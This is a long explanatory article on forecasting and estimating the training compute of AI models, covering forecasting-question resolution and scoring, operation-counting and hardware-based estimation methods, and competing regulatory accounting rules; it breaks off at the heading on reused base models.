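# Forecasting Questions on AI Training Compute: Resolving Them on Published Estimates and Checking Those Estimates from Papers

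## What is training compute, and why forecast it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers and regulators use it as a rough measure of a model's scale. On forecasting platforms, websites where people assign probabilities to future events, users forecast how high it will go. Developers seldom publish the number for their largest models, so outsiders, including the platforms that must decide which forecasts came true, usually have to rely on estimates.

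One such question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting platform run by the research organisation RAND. Forecasters give one probability that a US organisation will train a model with at least 10^27 operations before 1 June 2027, and a separate probability that an organisation elsewhere will. Both can happen, so the two probabilities need not add up to 100%. In mid-December 2025 the crowd put them at 81% and 55%, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page.

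Suppose a company releases a large model in spring 2027 and publishes nothing about how it was trained. Somebody still has to decide whether training took 10^27 operations or, say, 6 × 10^26, and it is not obvious how anyone outside the company would know.

### Units, parameters, tokens and training runs

Computers store most of the numbers inside an AI model in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of such numbers, so multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two FLOP. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures its speed. Many writers use "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, so readers have to tell from context which they mean.

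Some older papers and questions use a third unit, the petaFLOP/s-day, which is the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The forecasting platform Metaculus used this unit in its 2021 question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*. The RAND threshold of 10^27 FLOP is about 11.6 million petaFLOP/s-days. A cluster of chips that sustained 10^20 operations per second would need about 116 days to do that much work.

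A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion of them. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens. A training run is this whole process, from start to finish. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, the run for Llama 2 70B used about 1,000 chips for 1,728 hours, or 72 days. It took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the RAND threshold.

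GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gives a closer comparison. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and 10^27 is about 48 times that. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could already do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. At that rate, the whole site would need about two months to reach 10^27 FLOP. Enough hardware for such a run therefore existed within three months of the question's opening. It was still uncertain whether any developer would commit so much of it to one model, and whether outsiders would find out.

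### How a forecasting question works

The headline of a forecasting question gives an event, a threshold and a deadline. People can enter and revise their forecasts between the question's opening and closing dates. The resolution criteria specify what evidence will settle the question, and they normally name a resolution source, the publication or database whose figure counts. The platform's administrators apply these criteria to resolve the question as Yes or No.

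They can also annul (or void) a question, which cancels it without an answer, so no forecast receives a score. In January 2025, Metaculus annulled *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), a question about a model of at least 10^26 FLOP. It was due to close at the start of 2026, and the community's forecast stood at 90% at the time.

Scoring compares each forecast with the resolution. One common rule, the Brier score, takes the forecast probability p, subtracts it from 1 if the answer is Yes or from 0 if the answer is No, and squares the result. Lower is better. Under this rule a forecast of 81% earns (1 − 0.81)² = 0.036 if the question resolves Yes and 0.81² = 0.656 if it resolves No. A person who believes that the real chance is q should expect a score of

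q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best by stating what they actually believe, but the belief that counts is about how the question will resolve.

This qualification matters more for training compute than for most subjects, because the evidence sits in the developer's own records. The winner of an election is public, so the official result and the event are practically the same thing. For training compute, the RAND Forecasting Initiative accepts developers' statements first and Epoch AI's estimates where there are none. Suppose a model took 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to train, but its developer publishes no figure and Epoch AI estimates 8 × 10^26, which is below the question's threshold. If no other model qualifies, the question resolves No, and the forecasters who were right about the training run lose points.

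A careful forecaster has to allow for this. Write A for the event that some eligible model truly reached the threshold, and R for the event that the resolution source puts a model at or above it. Then

P(Yes) = P(A) × P(R given A) + P(not A) × P(R given not A).

Suppose A has a probability of 70%, the source has an 85% chance of registering a real crossing, and it has a 5% chance of reporting one that did not happen. The probability that the source reports a crossing is then 0.595 + 0.015, or 61%. A forecast of 70% would be for the crossing itself, which is a slightly different question. Another Metaculus question makes this distinction more explicit by referring to the highest "estimated" computation used in large training runs.

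The RAND criteria go by a model's publication date, although the headline refers only to training, so a model that a company finishes training in April 2027 but doesn't publish until autumn does not count.

### Why people forecast it

One reason to forecast training compute is that very large training runs need very large clusters, so a compute forecast is partly a forecast of whether investors will keep paying for them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects compute from the amount invested in hardware, the operations per second that each dollar buys, and the length of the run. By its figures, investment in the largest run had grown about threefold a year, and training compute 4.6-fold. Its middle scenario reaches a $200 billion cluster by 2030.

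The link is looser than it looks because a company's compute bill covers much more than its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Companies also use compute to serve customers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Yet the company says that most of the models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train.

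It is no longer clear how fast training compute is growing. Epoch AI reports that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimated that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold a year, compute doubles about every five months, so extrapolating from Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives a run of 10^27 FLOP around the end of that year. But in July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Developers may have stopped enlarging their biggest runs at the old pace, or they may have enlarged them without disclosing it, and it is hard to tell which from public information. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers some evidence for the first explanation. It points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its initial training if OpenAI had continued the pattern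 of its earlier GPT models, and that the company broke with that pattern.

People also forecast compute because it is a rough guide to what models can do. Models trained with more compute have generally scored better on standard tests, and the relationship is close enough for Epoch AI to infer compute from scores when a developer discloses nothing. People disagree about how long this will hold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in December 2026 that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less well than outsiders expect. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. One commentator in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity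 As Measure of Intelligence* prefers this to compute alone because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to lie in efficiency. If they are right, a forecast that training compute will pass 10^27 FLOP by June 2027 is a weaker guide to capability than the same forecast would have been in 2023.

The third reason is legal. Lawmakers wanted a figure that identifies powerful models before anyone has tested them, and several chose training compute:

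- The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, date the resulting duties on providers from August 2025.
- California's SB 53, a law on the developers of frontier models, uses 10^26 and has been in force since January 2026.
- The US AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, also used 10^26. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

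The thresholds may move. Anthropic supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers' models, arguing that SB 53's higher threshold can miss capable models, according to IT之家. A regulator also needs to know how many models a threshold will catch. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (both 90% intervals). Epoch AI's middle projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, while its cautious and aggressive scenarios gave 10 and 80. Both studies extrapolate from Epoch AI's database, so any systematic error in its estimates carries over into the counts.

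The main figures compare as follows.

| Training compute (FLOP) | In petaFLOP/s-days | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^23 | 9,300 | Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI's figure |
| 10^25 | 116,000 | EU AI Act threshold |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | 243,000 | GPT-4, Epoch AI's estimate |
| 10^26 | 1.16 million | California SB 53 threshold |
| 5 × 10^26 | 5.8 million | Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate |
| 10^27 | 11.6 million | RAND question |

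### Where the published figures come from

A developer's statement is in principle the best evidence of training compute, because the developer holds the records. Such statements are rare for the largest training runs. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It described only one figure, for Inflection-2, as directly reported by the developer. For eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no figure, only a judgement that they probably belonged on the list.

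Companies withhold the figure mainly for competitive reasons, and what they do disclose may not be enough to settle a question. On 4 December 2026, for example, Anthropic gave an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP for "most" of its 2026 models, but no figure for each one, which would do little to settle a question about a particular model. In an accompanying post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), remarks that labs rarely share such data from their training. The disclosure still led to changes in outside estimates. backslashN (2026) shared the news on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*. The commenter Vladimir Nesov, who had earlier guessed there that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, now thought that some of them probably fell below 10^26, and halved his guess of the computing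 hardware behind them. If he has picked out the right models, his first figure was at least three times too high.

When developers don't disclose a model's training compute, most people turn to Epoch AI's database, which is free and covers models from 1950 onwards. An automated search looks for new releases every week, and staff add others by hand. Epoch AI's *AI Models* says that major models should appear within two weeks of release, but it does not claim that the list is complete. If a publication states the training compute, Epoch AI copies the figure. Otherwise it estimates the figure from the model's design and training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran, and grades the entry for uncertainty.

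In late November 2026 the database held 3,731 models and gave a training compute figure for 1,429 of them, or 38%. It also recorded details that can be used to estimate compute, with the number of parameters for 64% of models, the number of chips for 23% and the length of training for 15%. Estimates from hardware also depend a good deal on the share of the chips' top speed that went into useful work, which Epoch AI had for only 63 models, about 2%. Many entries include notes on the reasoning, so a reader can redo the calculation. The notes for Llama 2 70B estimate 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from the parameters and tokens, a difference of about 9% for a model that Epoch AI counts among the best documented of recent years.

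## How is training compute calculated from a paper?

The two estimates for Llama 2 70B come from two short formulas. Operation counting uses the number of parameters and tokens, and the hardware method uses the number of chips, the time they ran and the speed they reached. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from entering the wrong number.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of layers that multiply a list of numbers by a table of parameters. A layer that turns 1,000 input numbers into 2,000 output numbers has 2 million parameters, one for each pair of input and output. To calculate one output, the computer multiplies each input by the parameter for that pair and adds up the results, which takes about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions. All 2,000 outputs take about 4 million FLOP, or 2 per parameter. The same ratio holds for the other layers of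 this kind, so sending one token through the whole model (the forward pass) takes about 2 FLOP per parameter.

Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. Starting from the error in the model's output, the software goes back through the layers. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on that layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and it uses the second result for the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists an exception for a model's first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass a result to. Changing the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but the software does this only once per batch, and a batch in a large run can hold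 millions of tokens.

Together the two passes take 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processed. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this approximation to compare models of very different sizes. For Llama 2 70B it gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's notes.

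D counts repeated text every time the model trains on it, because each pass takes the same compute. If a paper doesn't give D, it can be calculated by multiplying the number of training steps by the number of tokens in each batch. The standard run of Kaplan and colleagues had 250,000 steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens. Their dataset held about 23 billion tokens, so the model saw the text nearly six times.

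The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should apply the AI Act's compute thresholds, include a more extreme case. A model with 2.6 billion parameters made 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens. D is therefore about 10 trillion tokens, and the training compute is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the dataset's size as D would make the estimate 164 times too low.

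### Which parameters count

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 501.3 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain 256 parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks 8 of them for each token. The model therefore uses only 23.4 billion parameters per token, called its active parameters, and P should be this smaller number.

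Using total parameters instead of active ones can change a model's legal status. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens during pretraining, the initial training on text. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters and 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP with total parameters. The second figure is 21 times higher and exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Even the active count may include parameters that aren't used in any arithmetic. A language model first looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table called the input embedding, and this lookup takes no multiplication. At the end, the model multiplies its result by a similar table to get a score for each possible next token, so that table belongs in the count. Kaplan and colleagues leave out both tables, while Reflection AI leaves out only the input embedding.

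Beam's published dimensions show whether its active parameter count includes the embedding tables. Its vocabulary has 151,936 tokens and its width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model, is 5,120, so each of the two tables holds 778 million parameters. Adding up the active parameters layer by layer gives 23.4 billion only if both tables are included. Leaving out the input table lowers the count to 22.7 billion and the compute estimate to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a change of about 3%. An error of this size rarely matters. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, accepts any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, and gives ignoring the embedding as an example.

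The formula is much less accurate for some image models. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at many positions in a picture, so it uses each parameter many times. Epoch AI therefore recommends counting connections instead of parameters, at 2 FLOP for each. A worked example in the same article has 16 filters, each of which takes 250 FLOP at each of 40,000 positions, or 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP in all. The article gives 1.0 × 10^12 for this layer, apparently because it uses the picture's dimensions in place of the filter's. The example's final answer is about 700 times too high, so the arithmetic is worth redoing even when it comes from a good source.

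### When attention adds to the total

For language models, the main computation missing from 6PD is part of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with other tokens in its context (the text it can take into account at once). The formula covers the parameters used to prepare these comparisons, but not the comparisons themselves. These multiply numbers from one token by numbers from another, so the compute they require depends on the length of the context.

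The size of the missing part is easy to work out for a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models. Let d be the model's width and n the number of tokens in its context. Each layer has four parameter tables of size d × d for attention and two of size d × 4d for further processing, which makes 12d² parameters. A forward pass through them takes 24d² FLOP per token. By the count of Kaplan and colleagues, the comparisons add 2nd. Relative to the rest, attention therefore adds

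2nd / 24d² = n / 12d.

The backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass for both parts, so the ratio stays the same over the whole of training.

Other papers use a larger attention term. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows a formula from Google's PaLM model in which the term is twice as large. Comparing a token with n others takes 2nd FLOP, and combining the results takes another 2nd, for a total of 4nd. But in a language model, each token normally attends only to the tokens before it, which on average make up half the context, so the total falls to 2nd. The larger figure is right for a program that calculates every comparison and then discards half of them.

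For a model with a width of 8,192, attention adds the following to 6PD:

| Context (tokens) | Counting earlier tokens only | Counting the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8% | 17% |
| 131,072 | 133% | 267% |

At the shorter context a reader can usually ignore attention, but at the longer one it takes more compute than the rest of the model. Developers often do most of the training at short contexts and lengthen them near the end, which limits how much compute attention adds. If this model were trained on 95% of its tokens at a context of 8,192 and 5% at 131,072, attention would add about 15% by the smaller count.

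The correction for attention also depends on the model's design. Beam's pretraining used sequences of 16,384 tokens, and at its width the simple correction, n/12d, comes to about 27%. Reflection AI puts the actual figure at about 2%, because five out of six layers attend only to the previous 512 tokens, and where several documents share a sequence, tokens attend only to their own document. The simple correction can therefore be less accurate than no correction, so a reader needs to know which kind of attention the model uses.

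The European Commission appears to have misstated this condition. Its guidelines allow 6PD for "large" models, and footnote 13 defines a large model as one with significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. But the condition in Kaplan and colleagues is about width. They leave attention out because the models they study are much wider than one twelfth of the context.

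One twelfth of a 131,072-token context is 10,923, so a model with a width of 8,192 fails the original test. The Commission's version requires only that the model have significantly more than 10,923 parameters. Every modern language model has far more than that, so the footnote as written excludes none of them. A model with a billion parameters would need a context of 12 billion tokens to fail.

The Commission expects companies' estimates to be accurate to within 30%. By the smaller count, attention alone adds more than 30% once the context exceeds 3.6 times the width, or about 29,500 tokens in this example. A company that trained mostly at longer contexts and relied on the footnote could therefore report a figure outside the 30% margin.

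### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Researchers call each attempt a rollout. Producing a rollout takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, while training on it costs the usual 6. If T_gen is the number of tokens generated and T_train the number trained on, then

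C ≈ 2 × P × T_gen + 6 × P × T_train.

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses this formula. If the model trains once on every token it generates, the two parts add up to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also uses 8, but raises it to 10 when a second, unchanging copy of the model processes every rollout. Developers use this copy to keep the trained model from drifting too far from its starting point.

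Often, though, the model trains on only a small part of what it generates. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of language-model agents, gives figures for a model with 8.2 billion parameters. Generation took 89% of the operations and training took 11%, so the formula implies about 24 tokens in generation for each token in training. The generation count includes the text the model read as well as what it wrote. The training software also drops any group of attempts at a task that all received the same score, because identical scores don't show which attempts were better. An outsider who knew only the number of tokens trained on and multiplied by 8 would get about a seventh of the true total.

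The number of rollouts is of little use without their length. Beam generated more than 100 million rollouts in its main reinforcement learning run. If each had 10,000 tokens and the model trained on all of them, this would come to about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of pretraining compute. At 100,000 tokens each, it would be more than half, even without counting attention, which takes more compute in long rollouts. How much of this counts as training compute depends on the accounting rule.

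### Counting chips and hours

The hardware method needs no information about the model. It multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U.

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed used for the operations the model requires. If the number of chips changed during the run, the European Commission recommends calculating each period separately and adding the results.

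Utilisation is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because it is hard to divide the work among thousands of chips so that all stay busy. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

That page works through the example of ImageGPT, a model for generating pictures that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI disclosed that the large version trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning that the number of V100 chips (made by Nvidia) multiplied by the number of days came to about 2,500. This gives N × L without revealing either. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%. With the days converted to seconds,

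C = 2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

OpenAI supplied the chip-days and the type of chip, and Epoch AI had to guess the rest. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. The guess about 16-bit numbers affects the estimate even more, because the chip's peak speed depends on the number format.

### Finding the right peak speed

Chips calculate faster with numbers stored in fewer bits. Training software can store a number in 32 bits (a format called FP32), 16 (FP16 or BF16) or 8 (FP8), and a chip's data sheet gives a separate peak speed for each. When a paper doesn't name the format, Epoch AI suggests assuming FP32 for work before 2019, and FP16 or BF16 for later large models from companies. The assumed format is sometimes little more than a guess. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it on one V100 for a week but did not report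 the format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. Epoch AI reckons these missing details could change the compute estimate fourfold.

The peak speed and the utilisation also have to refer to the same number format. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates a utilisation of about 23% for DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using a peak speed of 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second for FP8. The chip's 16-bit peak is half as high, so the same run would have a utilisation of about 46% measured against it. Either pair gives the right compute figure, but using 23% with the 16-bit peak would halve it, and using 46% with the FP8 peak would double it.

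The number format affects only how fast the hardware performs operations. In the training compute total, an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. Epoch AI, the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum all follow this convention.

Data sheets also often give a higher speed, marked with an asterisk, for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. It is normally double the ordinary, or dense, speed. Epoch AI considers the sparse speed relevant only to running a finished model, so an estimate of training compute should use the dense speed. The European Commission uses the dense speed in an example with 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. With a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, it gets about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The sparse speed would have given 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

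A similar factor of two comes from how people count a multiplication followed by an addition. Chips can do both in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add. Data sheets normally count this as two operations, but some profilers (tools that measure what a program does) count it as one. The reader has to double an operation count that a paper takes from one of these profilers. Kaplan and colleagues describe their 2 FLOP per parameter as "add-multiply operations", which might lead a reader to double a number that already counts additions and multiplications separately. Epoch AI also found that profilers can be very inaccurate because they miss some kinds of operation entirely.

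### What utilisation measures

Papers use two definitions of utilisation, which differ because of a technique for saving memory. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that are needed again in the backward pass. In a large model these can fill the chips' memory, so developers often discard them and recompute them later. Recomputing all of them takes a second forward pass, which raises the total from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8.

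*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines model FLOPs utilisation as counting only the operations that one forward and one backward pass require, and hardware FLOPs utilisation as counting every operation the chip performed, including recomputation. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude recomputation from training compute, so the hardware method needs model FLOPs utilisation.

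The paper's measurements show how much model and hardware utilisation can differ. With full recomputation, a model with 22 billion parameters took 1.42 seconds for each training step. Better memory management, which recomputed only a few operations that take little compute, cut this to 1.10 seconds, with model utilisation of 41.5% and hardware utilisation of 43.7%. For the slower version, the step times imply model utilisation of about 32% and hardware utilisation of about 43%. The chips were almost equally busy in both versions, but in the slower one a quarter of their operations were repeats. If a developer recomputes everything and reports hardware utilisation without saying which measure it is, an outsider's estimate of training compute will be a third too high.

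Utilisation and L also have to cover the same period. Beam's pretraining ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so at full speed the chips could have done 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Reflection AI gives a utilisation of 21% for steady running, which would mean 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But the run restarted about a hundred times and took a while to get back to speed each time, so the average over all executed steps was 18%, which gives 4.7 × 10^24. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model, and the rest went on failures, restarts, lost work and other uses of the cluster. Counting only that 77% gives 3.6 × 10^24, fairly close to the 3.2 × 10^24 from operation counting, whereas the estimate based on 21% for the whole period was 70% too high.

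Reported utilisation also depends on which operations the developer counts as required. Reflection AI uses 6 FLOP per active parameter and leaves out attention. It reports a utilisation of 13.7% for a later stage of training with contexts of 32,000 tokens, and 7.7% for one with 512,000. Some of that drop may be real, but attention makes up more of the computation at long contexts, and the company's measure doesn't count it.

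Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to choose one utilisation figure for a whole run. For Beam, 3.9 to 5.4 chips generated rollouts for every chip that trained on them, although generating a token takes only a third as much arithmetic as training on it. Unless Reflection AI threw away most of the rollouts, the generating chips must have had much lower utilisation than the training chips.

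### Why Epoch AI prefers to count operations

When a paper allows either method, Epoch AI counts operations, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. Utilisation varies from hour to hour, and its average depends on what the developer chose to include, whereas parameter and token counts are usually whole-run totals that a developer may or may not publish. The Frontier Model Forum also considers operation counting more precise, though it accepts the hardware method for a first estimate. The hardware method is still useful when the model's design makes its operations too complicated to count, or when a paper describes the machines in more detail than the model.

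If a developer publishes the utilisation, outsiders don't have to guess it, but the two methods are no longer independent. The developer calculates model FLOPs utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, roughly 6P, and dividing by the combined peak speed of all the chips. When an outsider puts that figure into N × L × H × U, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving 6P multiplied by the number of tokens, the same calculation as operation counting. The two answers will therefore agree even if the developer used the wrong number of parameters.

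## Which operations count as training?

Even a developer that recorded every operation its chips performed could give several honest figures for one model's training compute. It may have produced some of the training text with another model, abandoned an earlier run, or started from a model that another company had trained. An accounting rule specifies which of these count toward the total.

### Four accounting rules

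The Frontier Model Forum wrote its 2024 brief as advice to developers. The Forum uses training compute as a rough measure of capability, so it does not count operations that add nothing to the finished model.

The European Commission starts from a wider definition. The AI Act counts activities intended to improve a model before release, including synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training material) and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller set of chosen examples). In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks companies to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. This count determines whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters, so a company near the threshold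 may need two figures for the same model.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want regulators to count everything a developer spends on a project, including data creation and abandoned runs. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, and open resources that other developers give away.

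Epoch AI defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, and excludes what it calls ancillary uses, such as generating synthetic data. This definition matters most for forecasting because platforms often use Epoch AI's database when a developer publishes no figure.

The table shows whether each activity counts. "Silent" means that the published rule doesn't address it.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Epoch AI |
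|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Silent, but implied | Yes | Yes, except work that only reduces risks | Yes |
| Synthetic data, including discarded samples | Silent | Yes, unless the data are public | Yes | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Silent | No | Yes, unless it is another developer's free open model | Silent |
| Discarded runs | No | No, if only people learned from them | Yes | Silent |
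| Recomputed activations | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reused base models | Yes, if the developer combines several and trains the result; otherwise silent | Yes | Yes, except other developers' free open models | Yes |

In practice, Epoch AI's figures also usually leave out discarded runs and the training of teacher models. When Epoch AI counts operations, it uses the released model's parameters and training tokens, so the result excludes any other training.

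### Recomputation and discarded runs

The Forum leaves out the operations used to recompute activations because they only repeat earlier calculations, and a developer with more memory could skip them and end up with an identical model.

Casper and colleagues object to this exclusion and several of the Forum's others. They argue that once a law depends on the total, developers will try to move work into categories that don't count. This worry is fair for most of the disputed activities but weak for recomputation, because repeating a calculation doesn't teach the model anything, so developers can't use it to hide useful training. Even full recomputation adds only a third to the total, and counting it would give two identical models different totals if only one was trained with it.

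They have a stronger case on discarded runs. Suppose a company trains five versions of a model and releases the best one. The Forum would count only one run because the finished model contains nothing from the other four, but the company needed all five to find the best one.

The Commission accepts this reasoning for data. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute used for all 100, because it needed them to get the 10. But the Commission rejects the reasoning for experiments, and excludes compute that helps only through what people learn from it. Its guidelines don't mention choosing between finished models, which seems to fall between the two cases.

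The choice of which operations to count could change a training compute estimate substantially. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of final training runs with what three companies spent on research and development compute. Final runs made up 9.6% of this spending for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. (Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.) The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released and other research.

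A rule that counted all of this would give totals four to ten times higher. That is an upper limit, because the figures are in dollars and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. Some research also benefits several models, and it isn't clear how to divide its compute among them. Casper and colleagues admit that such grey areas are inevitable, and propose requiring developers to submit itemised accounts that an auditor can check. Without those accounts, outsiders usually cannot find out about a discarded run or how large it was.

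### Synthetic data and distillation

Generating synthetic data used to take a small share of the compute for most models. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of that model's pretraining budget, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The share depends on the size of the model that generates the data, since a large model can use more compute to generate a token than a small model uses to train on it.

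Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", raises a harder problem. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next, but a teacher can score every possible next token, which gives the student more to learn from. In *Three challenges facing compute-based AI policies* (2025), an article written with a Google DeepMind newsletter, Epoch AI argued that compute thresholds leave out most of the compute behind such models. Developers use compute to train the teacher, produce its scores and train the student, but policies typically count only the student's training. The article's main example is DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

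This is a good argument that a student's training compute can be a poor guide to its capabilities, but it doesn't show that the teacher's compute belongs in the student's total. If a teacher took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its developer distilled five small models from it, adding the teacher's compute to each would put all five above the EU threshold. A regulator worried about capability might accept this, but it would mislead anyone tracking the size of training runs. DistilBERT is also a small model from the early days of distillation, and its savings may not carry over to the largest current models.

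The compute for running the teacher is easier to assign, because the developer uses it for one particular student. The Commission exempts the teacher's training but doesn't mention the teacher's forward passes, so the Commission's general rule seems to include them.

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to warn against narrow accounts of training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts training at 2.788 million chip-hours, of which post-training (everything after pretraining and the extension to longer contexts) took only 5,000, or 0.2%. But during post-training DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from its R1 models, and the total leaves out the training of those models. Casper and colleagues conclude that the true cost was much greater than the reported figure of just under $6 million.

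How much greater the total is depends on what else counts. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, one of the R1 models, took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. If DeepSeek-V3's teacher was similar, counting only the teacher's reinforcement learning would make a fairly modest difference to the total.

DeepSeek's later models make the teacher exemption harder to apply. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each of several fields, including mathematics and coding, by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The company then distilled the specialists into a single model for release. The Commission's exemption appears to cover the specialists' training because they were teachers, even though the released model gets much of its specialised skill from them. The Forum excludes discarded versions because nothing from them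 goes into the final model, but that reason doesn't apply to the specialists. Epoch AI includes post-training but doesn't say whether training a specialist counts as part of it.

### Reused base models

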